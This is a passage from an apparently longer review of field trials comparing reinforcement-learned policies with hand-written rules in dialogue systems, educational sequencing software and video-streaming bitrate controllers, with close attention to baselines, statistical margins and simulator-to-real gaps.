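A ratio between a negative score and a positive one has no clear meaning. The figure of 18 appears to be the difference between the two scores divided by the learned policy's score (666/38). The same calculation for the simulated users gives about 40, not 50. Both figures also depend on where zero is on the scale. Adding 10,000 points to every dialogue's score would leave the difference between the policies unchanged, but the learned policy's score with real users would then be only 7% higher than the baseline's.

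Other measures give a better idea of what users gained. Seventeen people each did 12 tasks by typing while counting objects in a driving simulation. With the learned policy, dialogues averaged 5.1 turns instead of 5.9, and the screen showed about 9 songs instead of 52. Participants rated task ease at 5.5 instead of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings as a whole were about 10% higher. They did no better or worse at the driving task.

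The learned policy scored about the same with real users as with simulated ones, but the policy that imitated the operators scored much higher with real users. Rieser and Lemon found that real users tended to start with the most specific detail they had, which shortened the search, whereas simulated users mostly answered whatever the system had asked. The learned policy's lead was therefore 2.7 times as large in simulation as with real users, almost entirely because the imitation policy scored too low in simulation.

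A hand-written rule might have done nearly as well as the learned policy. In the reported dialogues, the learned policy put a list on the screen once fewer than 15 songs matched, because the reward was highest near that number. A designer who had seen the reward formula could have written a rule with the same limit.

### Open-ended conversation

In the summer of 2017, Serban and colleagues tested learned policies in casual conversation with users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Their system had 22 programs that could propose replies, and the policy chose among the proposals. Users scored each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The team collected about 3,000 scores across three experiments, but only the first included a hand-written policy. Before that experiment, the team also ran each policy in the Bottleneck Simulator, which it had fitted to recorded conversations.

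| Policy | Average return in the simulator | Average score from users |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | −11.3 | 2.86 |
| Trained in the simulator | −6.5 | 3.15 |
| Trained on recordings, using users' final scores | −7.3 | 2.86 |
| Trained on recordings, using estimated rewards (REINFORCE) | −10.2 | 2.84 |
| Trained to predict crowd workers' ratings of replies | −6.5 | 2.80 |
| Trained on recordings, using estimated rewards (regression) | −24.2 | 2.74 |

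Users scored the policy trained in the simulator 0.29 points higher than the rules. The researchers marked this difference as statistically significant, but their printed margins of error imply a p-value of about 0.06, before correcting for the fact that it was the best of five learned policies. Users scored none of the other four higher than the rules, although three had beaten the rules in the simulator. The policy trained on crowd workers' ratings had the highest simulated return by a narrow margin, but users scored it slightly below the rules.

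The other two experiments compared only the simulator-trained policy with the one trained on recordings and users' final scores. The simulator-trained policy scored 2.92 against 3.06 in one and 3.06 against 3.03 in the other. When the three experiments are combined and weighted by precision, the two policies performed equally well. Since the policy trained on recordings only matched the rules in the first experiment, the trial is weak evidence that either policy was better than the rules.

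In all these trials, the learned policies chose from a short list of actions or ready-made replies. A language-model agent writes its own sentences, and its natural baseline is often the same model with a carefully written prompt. The size of the earlier gains is therefore weak evidence about trained language-model agents. Benchmarks such as τ-bench can compare trained and prompted agents cheaply, but only with simulated customers.

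### What the successful trials have in common

Learning helped most where the baseline kept repeating a serious mistake. TownInfo's rule kept returning to slots that the recogniser could not fill, the broadband rule kept using technical names with people who had already asked about several of them, and the imitated operators displayed dozens of songs to someone driving. In the first two cases, the rule ignored a clue in the user's earlier responses. Casual conversation has no equally obvious mistake to correct, which may be why the learned policies gained so little there.

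Designers had also narrowed the problem before learning began. NJFun chose between two actions at each of 42 points in the dialogue. The broadband policy chose only between a name and a description, while a hand-written controller decided which instruction came next. The restaurant system's designers ruled out several ways of presenting results so that the trained policy would work with the rest of the system. Such limits reduce the harm a learned policy can do and make simulation easier. The broadband simulator mainly had to predict whether a user would ask for clarification, which may explain how 12 recorded dialogues could be enough.

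Learned policies improved what users accomplished more often than what they thought of the system. Janarthanam and Lemon suggested that people may need to try both policies before they can judge them, since each of their students had used only one. That can't be the whole explanation, because TownInfo's users tried both and had no clear preference. The music player's users also tried both and clearly preferred the learned policy, but the baseline there was much worse, and users would easily notice a list of 52 songs.

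Designers could write much of what the policies learned as simple rules, such as having TownInfo skip a slot after two failed attempts, or having the broadband system describe everything once a user has asked about two names. None of these trials tested such an improved rule against the policy that inspired it, so the results support using learning to discover better rules at least as strongly as they support deploying a learned policy. NJFun's policy would be harder to copy by hand, because its decisions to confirm depended on a combination of the recogniser's confidence, the item in question and how the call had gone so far.

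## Do learned teaching policies help students more than expert or simple rules?

In teaching software, an adaptation policy chooses what a student does next: which word to practise, which problem to attempt, or whether to study a worked solution first. Learned policies have often taught students more than a random order did, most reliably with vocabulary. There is much less evidence that they teach more than an expert's design or a good adaptive rule.

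Teaching uses the same mathematics as the booking line. The hidden state is what the student knows, the actions are the available activities, and the reward is usually what the student has learned by the end. A student may guess a right answer or slip on an easy question, so the software works with a belief about what the student knows. Teaching was one of the problems that led to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes. Richard Smallwood tested a learned teaching policy on students in 1962, and his doctoral student Edward Sondik later worked out the general case.

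### Half of the trials favoured learning

The broadest evidence comes from a 2019 review, whose authors wanted to know why two of their own experiments had shown no benefit. They collected controlled experiments that compared ways of sequencing activities for real students. In each experiment, student data had to have shaped at least one policy, either directly or through a fitted model of learning. A policy based on a fitted model also had to choose activities that were at least roughly the best according to that model. These criteria could allow a policy that looked only one step ahead, but they excluded any policy based on a model with parameters set by hand.

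The search, which ran to December 2018, found 34 papers describing 41 studies. At least 42 other papers produced teaching policies from records or simulations but did not test them on students.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Learned policy beat every baseline | 21 |
| No overall difference, but low-performing students benefited | 4 |
| Learned policy beat some baselines but not others | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
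| A baseline beat the learned policy | 1 |

These figures add up to 40, but the review gives the total as 36 when it reports the 21 wins. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) repeats the figure of 21 out of 36, or 58%. But the review's analysis of baselines covers 41 studies, so the true share is probably about half.

Even that share may be too high, because a study counted as a success if the learned policy was significantly better on at least one outcome, and studies that measured several outcomes had more chances to qualify. The studies that found a benefit often reported large effects, of 0.8 standard deviations or more. Many of them took place in a single laboratory session, where students saw the material only through the software. Of the 15 classroom studies, three found that the learned policy beat the baselines,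 and four found a benefit only for low-performing students.

### Vocabulary and the psychology of memory

Learned policies did best at teaching independent facts, such as the German words for a list of English ones, where they beat the baselines in 11 of 14 studies. The policy has to balance teaching new words against reviewing words that the student is about to forget. Psychologists have studied memory for such lists since the nineteenth century. One of their firmest findings, the spacing effect, is that people remember a word better if they practise it at intervals than if they repeat it many times in a row.

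In *An Approach to the Psychology of Instruction*, Atkinson and Paulson (1972) explained how to derive the best teaching strategy from a description of learning, though they acknowledged that their examples involved fairly simple tasks. Atkinson's vocabulary experiment illustrates the method with a model in which each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Practice can make a word permanently learned, but a temporarily learned word can become unlearned again while the student practises others. The student answers correctly in both learned states, so a correct answer does not show whether the knowledge will last.

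Suppose practice makes a word permanent with probability 0.1 if it is unlearned and 0.4 if it is temporarily learned. The program's beliefs about three words might be these:

| Word | Unlearned | Temporary | Permanent | Chance that practice makes it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13 |
| Hund | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.29 |
| Brot | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

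Atkinson's policy would present "Hund", because it always chose the word most likely to become permanent at the next step. Planning further ahead was too hard to compute. Students taught this way did 108% better than students who saw words in random order. Those who chose their own words did 53% better than the random group.

The quality of the memory model mattered. Two of the three vocabulary studies in which learned policies did not do better used a model that leaves out forgetting, so spacing practice has no benefit under that model. Another study compared two learned policies with a random order, and only the policy with the more sophisticated model did significantly better.

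If all words are equally hard, the best policy under the model without forgetting is to present the word with the shortest current run of correct answers. This policy doesn't depend on the model's parameter values, so a teacher could follow it with paper cards and no data. The review counted it as a learned policy, but apart from being derived from a model, it is a rule-based controller. Another early model, in which each presentation reduces the chance of an error by a constant factor, leads to the even simpler policy of going through the whole list repeatedly, which researchers often used as a baseline.

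In the only study where a baseline won, the baseline was also adaptive. It scheduled words based on whether students answered correctly and how quickly, using a psychological model with parameters that the researchers set by hand rather than fitted to data. Students learned more from it than from the policy that used Atkinson's older and poorer model of memory, even though that model was fitted to student data.

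### Review schedules against good rules

Some vocabulary trials used reasonable baselines. Pavlik and Anderson (2008) extended a general theory of human cognition to predict how practice and delay affect memory, and used it to schedule words. Their schedule beat a strategy people might naturally use with flashcards. Lindsey and colleagues (2014) found that personalised review did better than two fixed schedules, one that spaced units of vocabulary over time and one that kept each unit together.

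Lindsey and colleagues' program predicted whether a student would remember each item, using the item's difficulty, the student's ability and the history of study. A simple rule then used these predictions to choose what to review. Earlier simulations had suggested that such a rule, which picks the item whose chance of recall is closest to a set threshold, would be nearly as good as the best possible policy under two theories of memory. Like Fugu in video streaming, the program learned only to predict, so its success is evidence for learning how people forget but not for learning the whole teaching policy by trial and error.

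Flashcard programs already use adaptive rules that need no fitted model. In the Leitner system, a card moves to a box with a longer review interval after a correct answer and back to the first box after a mistake. SuperMemo lengthens the interval after each successful review, by an amount that depends on how easily the student remembered the card. Unlike a fixed schedule, both adapt to the student's answers. The review recommends both as baselines for future trials, since even the best vocabulary experiments had not shown that learned policies do better.

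### When one lesson depends on another

Results were weaker where the content was interdependent, as in mathematics. A policy for teaching fractions must determine when a student is ready to move from the number line to addition, and whether to go back if the student struggles with addition. None of the studies of such decisions found a learned policy that beat all its baselines. In one laboratory study with university students, learned policies beat a random order but not expert-designed or other heuristic sequences.

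One reason is the amount of data such a policy needs. If words are independent, a program can model each word separately, using only the records of progress on that word. Twenty related skills, each either learned or not, have 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. Researchers can reduce that number by specifying which skills depend on which, but they have to get the dependencies right. Psychology offers little help because it has no general principle, comparable to the spacing effect, for the best order of interdependent topics.

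The students' prior knowledge also made a difference. Participants in vocabulary experiments usually knew none of the words, so they started at a similar level and had plenty to learn. Most of the studies of interdependent content taught school mathematics, which the students were presumably also learning in class. Learning in class makes a student's knowledge harder to estimate and reduces the software's share of the effect on the final score.

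Results from trials on learning a concept from examples fall between these cases. In the Number Game, a student sees numbers that belong or don't belong to a hidden category and tries to identify it. A student who sees that 3, 7 and 11 belong may guess odd numbers. Learning that 9 doesn't belong makes prime numbers more likely. Policies built on psychological models of such guesses often taught faster than a random order, but in one team's trials no single policy beat the baselines on every concept task.

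In ten other studies, the content was fixed and the policy chose only the type of activity, such as solving a problem or reading a worked solution. Four found an overall benefit, and four found a benefit for low-performing students. A policy with only two or three actions needs less data, and psychology research again suggests that order matters, since beginners gain more from worked solutions and advanced students gain more from solving problems. But the studies usually compared the policy with a random choice between activities. They did not establish that a learned policy would help students more than a rule based on the psychological finding, such as starting with worked solutions and gradually removing steps as the student improves.

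### Weak baselines account for many of the wins

The review found 24 studies with a benefit, either overall or for low-performing students. Of these, 17 (71%) compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had not been shown to work well. Of the 17 studies without a benefit, 6 (35%) used only such weak baselines. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the choice of baseline made no difference.

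The same figures can be arranged by type of baseline, which shows more directly what a stronger comparison does:

| Baselines in the study | Studies | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Only random or weak learned policies | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| At least one stronger policy | 18 | 7 (39%) |

The studies differed in what they taught as well as in their baselines, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the baseline. A random order can also be a reasonable baseline, because it spaces vocabulary practice reasonably well and does little harm when both available activities are useful. At the other extreme, some researchers deliberately included a policy that minimised the reward, which any sensible rule might beat.

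### A win against an expert, measured in game levels

In a 2014 study of an educational game, Mandel and colleagues found that players given a learned policy completed significantly more levels than players given a random order or an expert-designed one. Their goal was to maximize the number of levels completed. They compressed thousands of features describing players to two, to keep a partially observable model manageable. They chose the policy before the trial by comparing candidates with importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that reweights old records instead of relying on a simulator.

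This comparison is stronger than most, but it doesn't show that players learned more. Players may complete more levels because the sequence teaches the skills well, is more enjoyable, or puts easier levels first. The experts may also have designed their sequence to teach, which would have given the learned policy an advantage because it was optimized for the measure used to judge the trial.

The winning policy was also a fixed sequence, the best one according to the fitted model. It was learned from data but did not adapt to individual players. Its advantage over the expert's sequence therefore came from a better order for players in general. Designers can reuse such an order without further learning.

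### A fractions tutor that gained nothing

The reviewers had tried a more ambitious task in their first experiment. Their tutor taught fourth and fifth graders to name, compare and add fractions. At every step, the learned policies could choose any of 155 activities, including single problems, groups of problems, and videos followed by questions.

To train the policies, the team first collected records from more than 1,000 pupils. Ordering activities at random would have covered the most possibilities but might have taught those pupils badly. As a compromise, the team drew the first 26 activities from an order that respected prerequisites and chose the rest at random from another 130. But 155 activities form 23,870 ordered pairs, so the team could not reliably tell from the records how every activity worked after every other one, and had to rely on a model of how pupils learned.

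They then ran a trial with more than 300 pupils and five policies. The baseline used only the type of problem common in tutoring software, which gives pupils repeated chances to work out and refine a skill. It chose problems at random within each topic and cycled through the three topics in order. Final test scores did not differ significantly between any of the policies, although the team's model had predicted a gain from adapting.

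One likely cause was the prediction's assumption that every pupil would do 40 problems, whichever policy chose them. In the trial, pupils with the baseline completed about 48 on average because its problems were quicker, while those with each of the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The prediction therefore included practice that pupils with the slower policies had no time to do. The learned policies may have chosen more useful activities but lost that advantage because the activities took longer. A second trial, with 220 pupils and a policy that took time into account, also found no significant difference.

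### Trials since the review

Riedmann and colleagues considered 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education and found that 37 relied on existing records or simulated data rather than tests on students. In response, they ran a five-week trial in a German primary school, using a reading app that educational psychologists had helped to design. When a child made a mistake, a cartoon owl commented on the answer, gave the solution or offered help. The owl followed a fixed schedule in the expert version, while a neural network chose among the three kinds of feedback in the other. The games and their order were the same in both versions.

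The trial included 56 children, and both groups improved. Among children with complete reading tests, the average percentile rank rose from 38 to 53 with the learned policy and from 34 to 51 with the expert schedule. The expert group gained about 3 points more, but the trial was too small to measure this difference precisely. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for the expert schedule to a 6-point advantage for the learned policy.

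The learned policy was also still experimenting on the children during the trial. It started with estimates from 144 earlier users and at first chose feedback at random 45% of the time. That share was set to fall to 8% after 1,850 interactions, about as many as an average child had in the five weeks. The policy's reward rose during the trial, but its choices did not stabilize. The reward counted correct answers in the app, so it could rise without the children reading any better. The result is weak evidence of how a fully trained policy would perform, but a school that adopted the system would have to go through the same period of trial and error.

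An earlier trial had a better outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020) describes a policy for online courses that needs neither existing course data nor labels for the skill each activity teaches. The policy compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. The number of assignments matters because an equally effective course with fewer assignments saves students time. However, the combined result does not mean that students learned more in every comparison.

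The largest recent test is a 2026 trial in ten Taipei high schools. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports results for 770 students on a five-month Python course. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard within each module, or to a policy that chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

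The policy estimated three numbers to represent each student's knowledge: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. To inform these estimates, a language model judged how many serious attempts the student had made and how productively the student had used the chatbot. The policy then simulated many sequences of difficulty levels, chose the one with the best predicted result, and assigned its first problem. After the student worked on that problem, the policy updated its estimates and planned again. People had fixed the form of the student model and the planning method, and had used pilot data to set some of the model's parameters.

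On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. It is much smaller than the effects in many of the older studies, but it comes from a whole course and an exam outside the software. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems. The researchers' analysis suggests that the adaptive group did better because it spent more time and made more attempts, but they did not assign effort at random, so they could not establish that it caused the gain.

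Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01). This agrees with the older finding that learned policies help most when the material is new. Judging by the reported p-values, however, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. All the students had volunteered for the course, as The Hechinger Report noted, so the effect may differ in compulsory classes.

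The trial isolates sequencing better than most. Chung and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for mixing several changes together or using weak baselines, but their own baseline did not adapt. A simple rule could have raised the difficulty when a student solved a problem in one or two serious attempts and lowered it after many failures, using the same language model to count the attempts. Without a third group taught by such a rule, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the learned student model and the planning, and how much any reasonable adjustment of difficulty would have produced.

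## Why did a simple streaming rule hold its own against learned controllers?

Unlike the Taipei trial, a 2019 video streaming trial with more than 600,000 streams compared a simple adaptive rule with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The rule, based on how much video was waiting to play, gave viewers better picture quality with about the same amount of stalling. It needs no forecast of the connection's speed, whereas the learned controller had trained in a simulator that left out much of how real connections behave. A later controller, also trained in simulation, clearly beat the rule on the same website, but caused more stalling than the rule when other researchers tested it elsewhere.

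### How the buffer rule works

A video player stores downloaded video in a buffer until it is played, and playback removes one second of video every second. If the connection carries 2,000 kilobits per second and the player requests video encoded at 1,000 kilobits per second, each second of downloading adds two seconds of video, so the buffer grows. If the video is encoded at 4,000, each second of downloading adds only half a second, so the buffer eventually runs empty and the picture freezes, which engineers call a stall.

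Most controllers estimate the connection's speed and choose a quality to match. But speeds change quickly, and in one Netflix session they ranged from 17,000 kilobits per second down to 500. Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014), in *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation*, proposed a family of rules called BBA, which choose the quality from the buffer instead. The simplest version, for a player that can hold 240 seconds of video, works like this:

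1. If the buffer holds 90 seconds or less, request the lowest quality.
2. If it holds 216 seconds or more, request the highest.
3. In between, calculate a target rate that rises in a straight line from the lowest to the highest.
4. Keep the current quality until the target reaches the next available rate above or below it.

Suppose the available rates run from 235 to 3,000 kilobits per second, with 1,050 and 1,750 next to each other in the list. A player at 1,050 moves up to 1,750 when the buffer reaches about 159 seconds, and moves back down only when the buffer falls to about 127 seconds. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching. As long as the connection can carry the lowest rate, the buffer starts to refill before it is empty, so the rule avoids needless stalls without any forecast.

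In a test with Netflix viewers, this version caused 10% to 30% fewer stalls per hour than the company's default controller. Picture quality was lower, mainly because the buffer starts empty, so the rule starts at the lowest quality. Huang and colleagues fixed this by using the measured download speed during the first few minutes. The improved rule matched the default controller's average video rate and still reduced stalls by 10% to 20%. BBA had therefore already worked well for real users, although papers on newer controllers often reported beating it.

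### The Puffer trial

Yan and colleagues ran their trial on Puffer, a free website they built to stream six American television channels live. The site randomly assigned each session to a controller without telling viewers which one. Each chunk of video lasted about two seconds and came in ten versions. The main experiment covered about eight months of 2019 and included 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video, sent to 54,612 internet addresses.

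Besides BBA, Pensieve and Fugu, the trial included two versions of model-predictive control (MPC), the more cautious of which is RobustMPC. Both used MPC's usual forecast, an average of recent speeds. The researchers measured picture quality in decibels (dB) using SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original.

| Controller | Learned part | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality | Average time on the player |
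|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | Every choice of quality | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 min |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the margin of error on each controller's stall time was between 13% and 21%, so the difference could easily be chance. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.30 dB lower. Controllers that planned ahead with a simple forecast did not reliably beat BBA either. MPC stalled more, and RobustMPC stalled less but had lower picture quality. Only Fugu did better than BBA on both measures.

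Viewers also stayed 5% to 9% longer with Fugu than with the other controllers. This result is harder to interpret because the whole difference came from sessions longer than three hours, and the researchers could not explain why.

Only 4% of streams stalled. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Almost any sensible controller would have avoided stalls for most viewers, so the ranking depended heavily on the minority with slow connections. As a result, the margins of error remained wide even with more than two years of video per controller.

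### Where Fugu's advantage came from

Fugu and MPC differed only in how they predicted download times, so Fugu's lower stall time (0.13%, compared with 0.22% for MPC) came from its learned predictions.

Their shared planner scores the next five chunks by adding up the picture quality of each, subtracting the size of every change in quality, and subtracting 100 points for each second of stalling. If the current quality is 16 dB, staying there scores 5 × 16 = 80. Moving up to 17 dB scores 5 × 17 − 1 = 84, with one point lost for the change. But if there is a 5% chance that the first larger chunk will arrive a second too late, the expected penalty of 5 points lowers that score to 79, and the planner stays at 16 dB.

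This calculation needs a probability for each possible download time. Given only the most likely time, the planner would predict no stall and switch to higher quality. Fugu's neural network gives probabilities for 21 ranges of download times, based on the size of the proposed chunk, recent downloads and technical data about the connection. When Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single forecast, stall time rose fivefold, though that test covered only 39 days of video. Replacing the neural network with a linear model increased stall time 2.5-fold.

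The researchers also trained the same design in an emulator, where real browsers played video over an artificial connection whose speed followed recorded traces. On Puffer, this version performed far worse than any other controller. Because the design was the same, the training data caused the poor performance. But the emulator differed from Puffer in several ways. Its traces came from a US government survey of home broadband, every connection had the same fixed delay, and all the clients played the same ten-minute clip. The experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible.

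The team retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of Puffer's records, but fresh data mattered less than expected. Versions up to 11 months old did just as well.

### Was the trial fair to Pensieve?

Fugu's result supports learning a forecast from real downloads, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in a simulator must fail, because Pensieve also differed from Fugu in other ways. The other four controllers received the SSIM score of every version of each upcoming chunk. Pensieve received only average bitrates and had learned to maximise bitrate, which the researchers could not change. Two chunks with the same bitrate can differ greatly in picture quality, since a still scene needs far less data than a football match.

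The different objective can't be the whole explanation, because BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve. The team also deployed Pensieve carefully. They asked its designers for advice, trained six versions, tried them on several real networks and used the best one. But Pensieve's original evaluation had mostly used a single test video, and Puffer needed the multi-video version, which Pensieve's designers had tested less.

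Its training traces could also have been the problem, since their speeds differed markedly from Puffer's. In January 2020 the team therefore trained another version on traces from Puffer and compared it with the original, BBA and Fugu over 244,028 streams. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

Retraining on local traces does not correct errors in how a simulator uses them. Pensieve's simulator applies the recorded speed to chunks of any size, but the measured speed depends on chunk size. Suppose a connection takes 0.2 seconds to start delivering data and then carries 8 megabits per second. A chunk of 1 megabit takes 0.325 seconds, an apparent speed of about 3 megabits per second. A chunk of 8 megabits takes 1.2 seconds, but a simulator that replays the speed measured on the small chunk would calculate 2.6 seconds. A policy trained on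 these inflated times would learn to avoid large chunks that the connection could handle.

Yan and colleagues suggested another difficulty, which is that reinforcement learning has to detect how a slightly different choice changes the reward, and large variations in connection speed can hide that effect.

### Training more often on rare connections

Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, argued that researchers had overlooked a simpler problem, which is that slow connections are rare in the training data. On Puffer, fewer than 6.5% of traces had an average speed too low for the highest quality. Training on randomly drawn traces therefore mostly covers connections where nearly every choice works, and includes few of the ones that cause stalls.

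Their method, Plume, changes how often each trace appears in training:

1. *Describe the traces.* The program calculates many statistics for each trace, such as its average speed and how sharply the speed changes. It sorts the traces into groups, checks which statistics best predict the groups, and discards the least useful ones. It repeats this with more groups until only informative statistics remain.
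2. *Group the traces.* Using those statistics, it sorts the traces again, so that slow connections and unstable ones, for example, end up in different groups.
3. *Change the odds.* It gives every trace a weight of 1/f, where f is its group's share of all traces.

If three groups contain 80%, 15% and 5% of the traces, their weights are 1.25, 6.7 and 20. Each group then supplies a third of the training, and a trace from the smallest group is picked 16 times as often as one from the largest. A second version of Plume keeps adjusting the weights to favour groups where the policy still seems to have the most to gain. In simulation with Puffer's traces, it did about as well as the fixed weights, so the team deployed the simpler version.

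Gelato, a new controller, was trained with Plume by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed Puffer's traces. One of the main objections to the test of Pensieve doesn't apply to Gelato, because it received the SSIM scores of upcoming chunks and was trained on Fugu's scoring formula. It ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, when the controllers in the comparison streamed a total of 59 years of video.

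Gelato with Plume spent 81% less time stalled than BBA and 78% less than Fugu. Its picture quality was 0.15 dB higher than BBA's and 0.12 dB higher than Fugu's. It was the first controller on Puffer to achieve statistically significant improvements in both stalling and picture quality. Fugu had the steadiest picture, with quality varying by 0.53 dB compared with Gelato's 0.77 dB. However, the version of Fugu in the comparison was trained in February 2019, more than three years before the test began.

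Patel and colleagues also tested a version of Gelato trained on randomly drawn traces. Based on their percentages, this version already stalled nearly 60% less than BBA and had a picture quality about 0.14 dB higher. Plume cut the remaining stall time by about half but barely improved picture quality. Most of the advantage over BBA therefore came from something other than rebalancing, such as Gelato's inputs, its objective or the design of its neural network. In simulation, rebalancing also improved Pensieve, but not to Gelato's level.

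Gelato's success shows that a policy trained in a simple trace-replaying simulator can beat a good rule with real viewers. The simulator's traces came from the same website that hosted the trial. Plume changes how often the simulator replays each trace but leaves the simulator's calculations unchanged. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that Plume can't help if the traces are incomplete or if real conditions have changed since they were recorded.

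### The same controllers outside Puffer

*Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when conditions change. The Zurich team built a testing platform called ABR-Arena, with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. They compared BBA, Fugu and the two versions of Gelato, which they called Maguro (trained with rebalanced traces) and Unagi (trained with random ones). They recruited 11,156 paid viewers from 93 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

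Both versions of Gelato stalled less than Fugu on Puffer in March 2025, but on the new platform the share of time they spent stalled was more than 3.5 times Fugu's. BBA came last on Puffer, but there it stalled less than either version of Gelato and about as little as Fugu, although its picture quality was worse than theirs. In São Paulo, the most difficult location, both versions of Gelato were stalled more than 3% of the time. The version trained with rebalanced traces did no better overall than the one trained with random traces. This fits Plume's stated limits, since sampling rare Puffer connections more often does not add kinds of connection that Puffer never recorded.

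This is strong evidence that the ranking on Puffer does not apply everywhere, but weaker evidence about why. The team collected only 510 hours of video across four controllers and four locations, including 20 in Mumbai. Sessions averaged 2 minutes and 45 seconds, compared with about half an hour on Puffer, so the opening moments, when the buffer is empty, had a much larger effect on the results. The viewers were different too. Even the server in Ohio, in the same country as Puffer's audience, produced more stalls than Puffer, so geography can't be the only cause.

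Puffer's audience may also have changed in a way that makes every controller look better. Hoffman and colleagues found that the same version of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019, without retraining. They think viewers with poor connections gave up on the site. Faster home internet could have had the same effect. In either case, later Puffer results come from easier conditions than the original trial.

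Pensieve had similar trouble when *StarCodex* (2026) tested several controllers by replaying 512 stretches of recorded Starlink satellite connections. It had the highest average bitrate, 117 megabits per second compared with 111 for RobustMPC, but stalled severely in 11.7% of sessions, compared with fewer than 0.8% for RobustMPC. Software selected these stretches for the benchmark, so the percentages do not describe ordinary Starlink use.

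If no controller is best everywhere, a player could switch between several. For *ReForge* (2026), the language model Opus 4.7 used profiles of several trained controllers and statistics about recorded connections to write a controller that decides which trained controller chooses the quality of each chunk.

### Small gains at Facebook and Kuaishou

Large video companies can test controllers on far more viewers than a university can. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for Facebook's website in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 traces from the company's viewers. They compared it with Facebook's existing hand-written rule for a week, over more than 30 million streams.

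The learned controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. Yan and colleagues noted that the overall change in stalls was within statistical noise, but the gain in bitrate was consistent throughout the week. Mao and colleagues attributed the modest gains partly to the website's audience, who mostly used well-connected computers, and partly to the learned controller having the same information as the rule.

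Viewers' browsers did not run the neural network. The team noticed that its decisions were nearly linear, and replaced it with a formula:

target bitrate = a × predicted speed + b × seconds of video in the buffer + c

The player then chose the highest available quality below the target. In simulation, this simplification increased the average stall rate by only 0.8%, but increased it by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. Engineers could read the formula and check it before release. When the team tried to learn a linear policy directly, it performed worse than the existing rule. Reinforcement learning was useful here for finding a better rule, as the dialogue trials had suggested it might be. But the researchers concluded that when a simple policy's form is already fixed, ordinary methods of tuning its numbers are more practical.

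Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, already used a rule called HYB to choose video quality. HYB picks the highest quality at which the next chunk of video is predicted to download in less than β times the seconds of video in the buffer. If β is 0.7 and the buffer holds 10 seconds, the predicted download time must be under 7 seconds. A lower β makes the rule more cautious. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps this rule and adds a system called LingXi, which adjusts β for each viewer.

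LingXi starts after a viewer has had a few stalls. A neural network estimates how likely that person is to leave when the video stalls, based on their reactions to earlier stalls. The system then simulates playback with different values of β and chooses the one with the fewest predicted exits. People who tend to leave when a video stalls therefore get a more cautious controller.

Kuaishou tested LingXi on 8% of its traffic, comparing two groups of viewers for five days without it and then switching it on for one group. Total viewing time rose by 0.15% and stall time fell by 1.3%. On connections slower than 2,000 kilobits per second, stall time fell by up to 15%. In simulation, LingXi had increased the share of videos watched to the end by as much as 43% when it tuned RobustMPC for users who followed fixed rules about when to leave. The two tests used different measures and controllers, so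 comparing their results does not directly measure the sim-to-real gap. But more than 90% of Kuaishou's users have no stalls on a typical day, which leaves little for any controller to improve.

A higher reward may not mean that people watch for longer. An earlier five-day test at the company compared the existing controller with two variants, one tuned for higher picture quality and the other for fewer stalls. The variant with fewer stalls scored best on the standard formula, which resembles Pensieve's reward, but Jia and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people watched.

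## Do learned policies beat fixed rules in health apps and adaptive interfaces?

In one of the largest trials of a health app, people whose messages came from a learned policy walked 238 more steps a day in the first month than people whose messages came from a fixed rule. In the second month the difference was 135 steps and could have been due to chance. The rule did no better than choosing messages at random. Studies of adaptive interfaces have been much smaller. In one, 18 people found menu items about 6% faster when a planning program rearranged the menu than when a hand-written rule did, but the rule had an obvious weakness.

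### How a bandit picks a message

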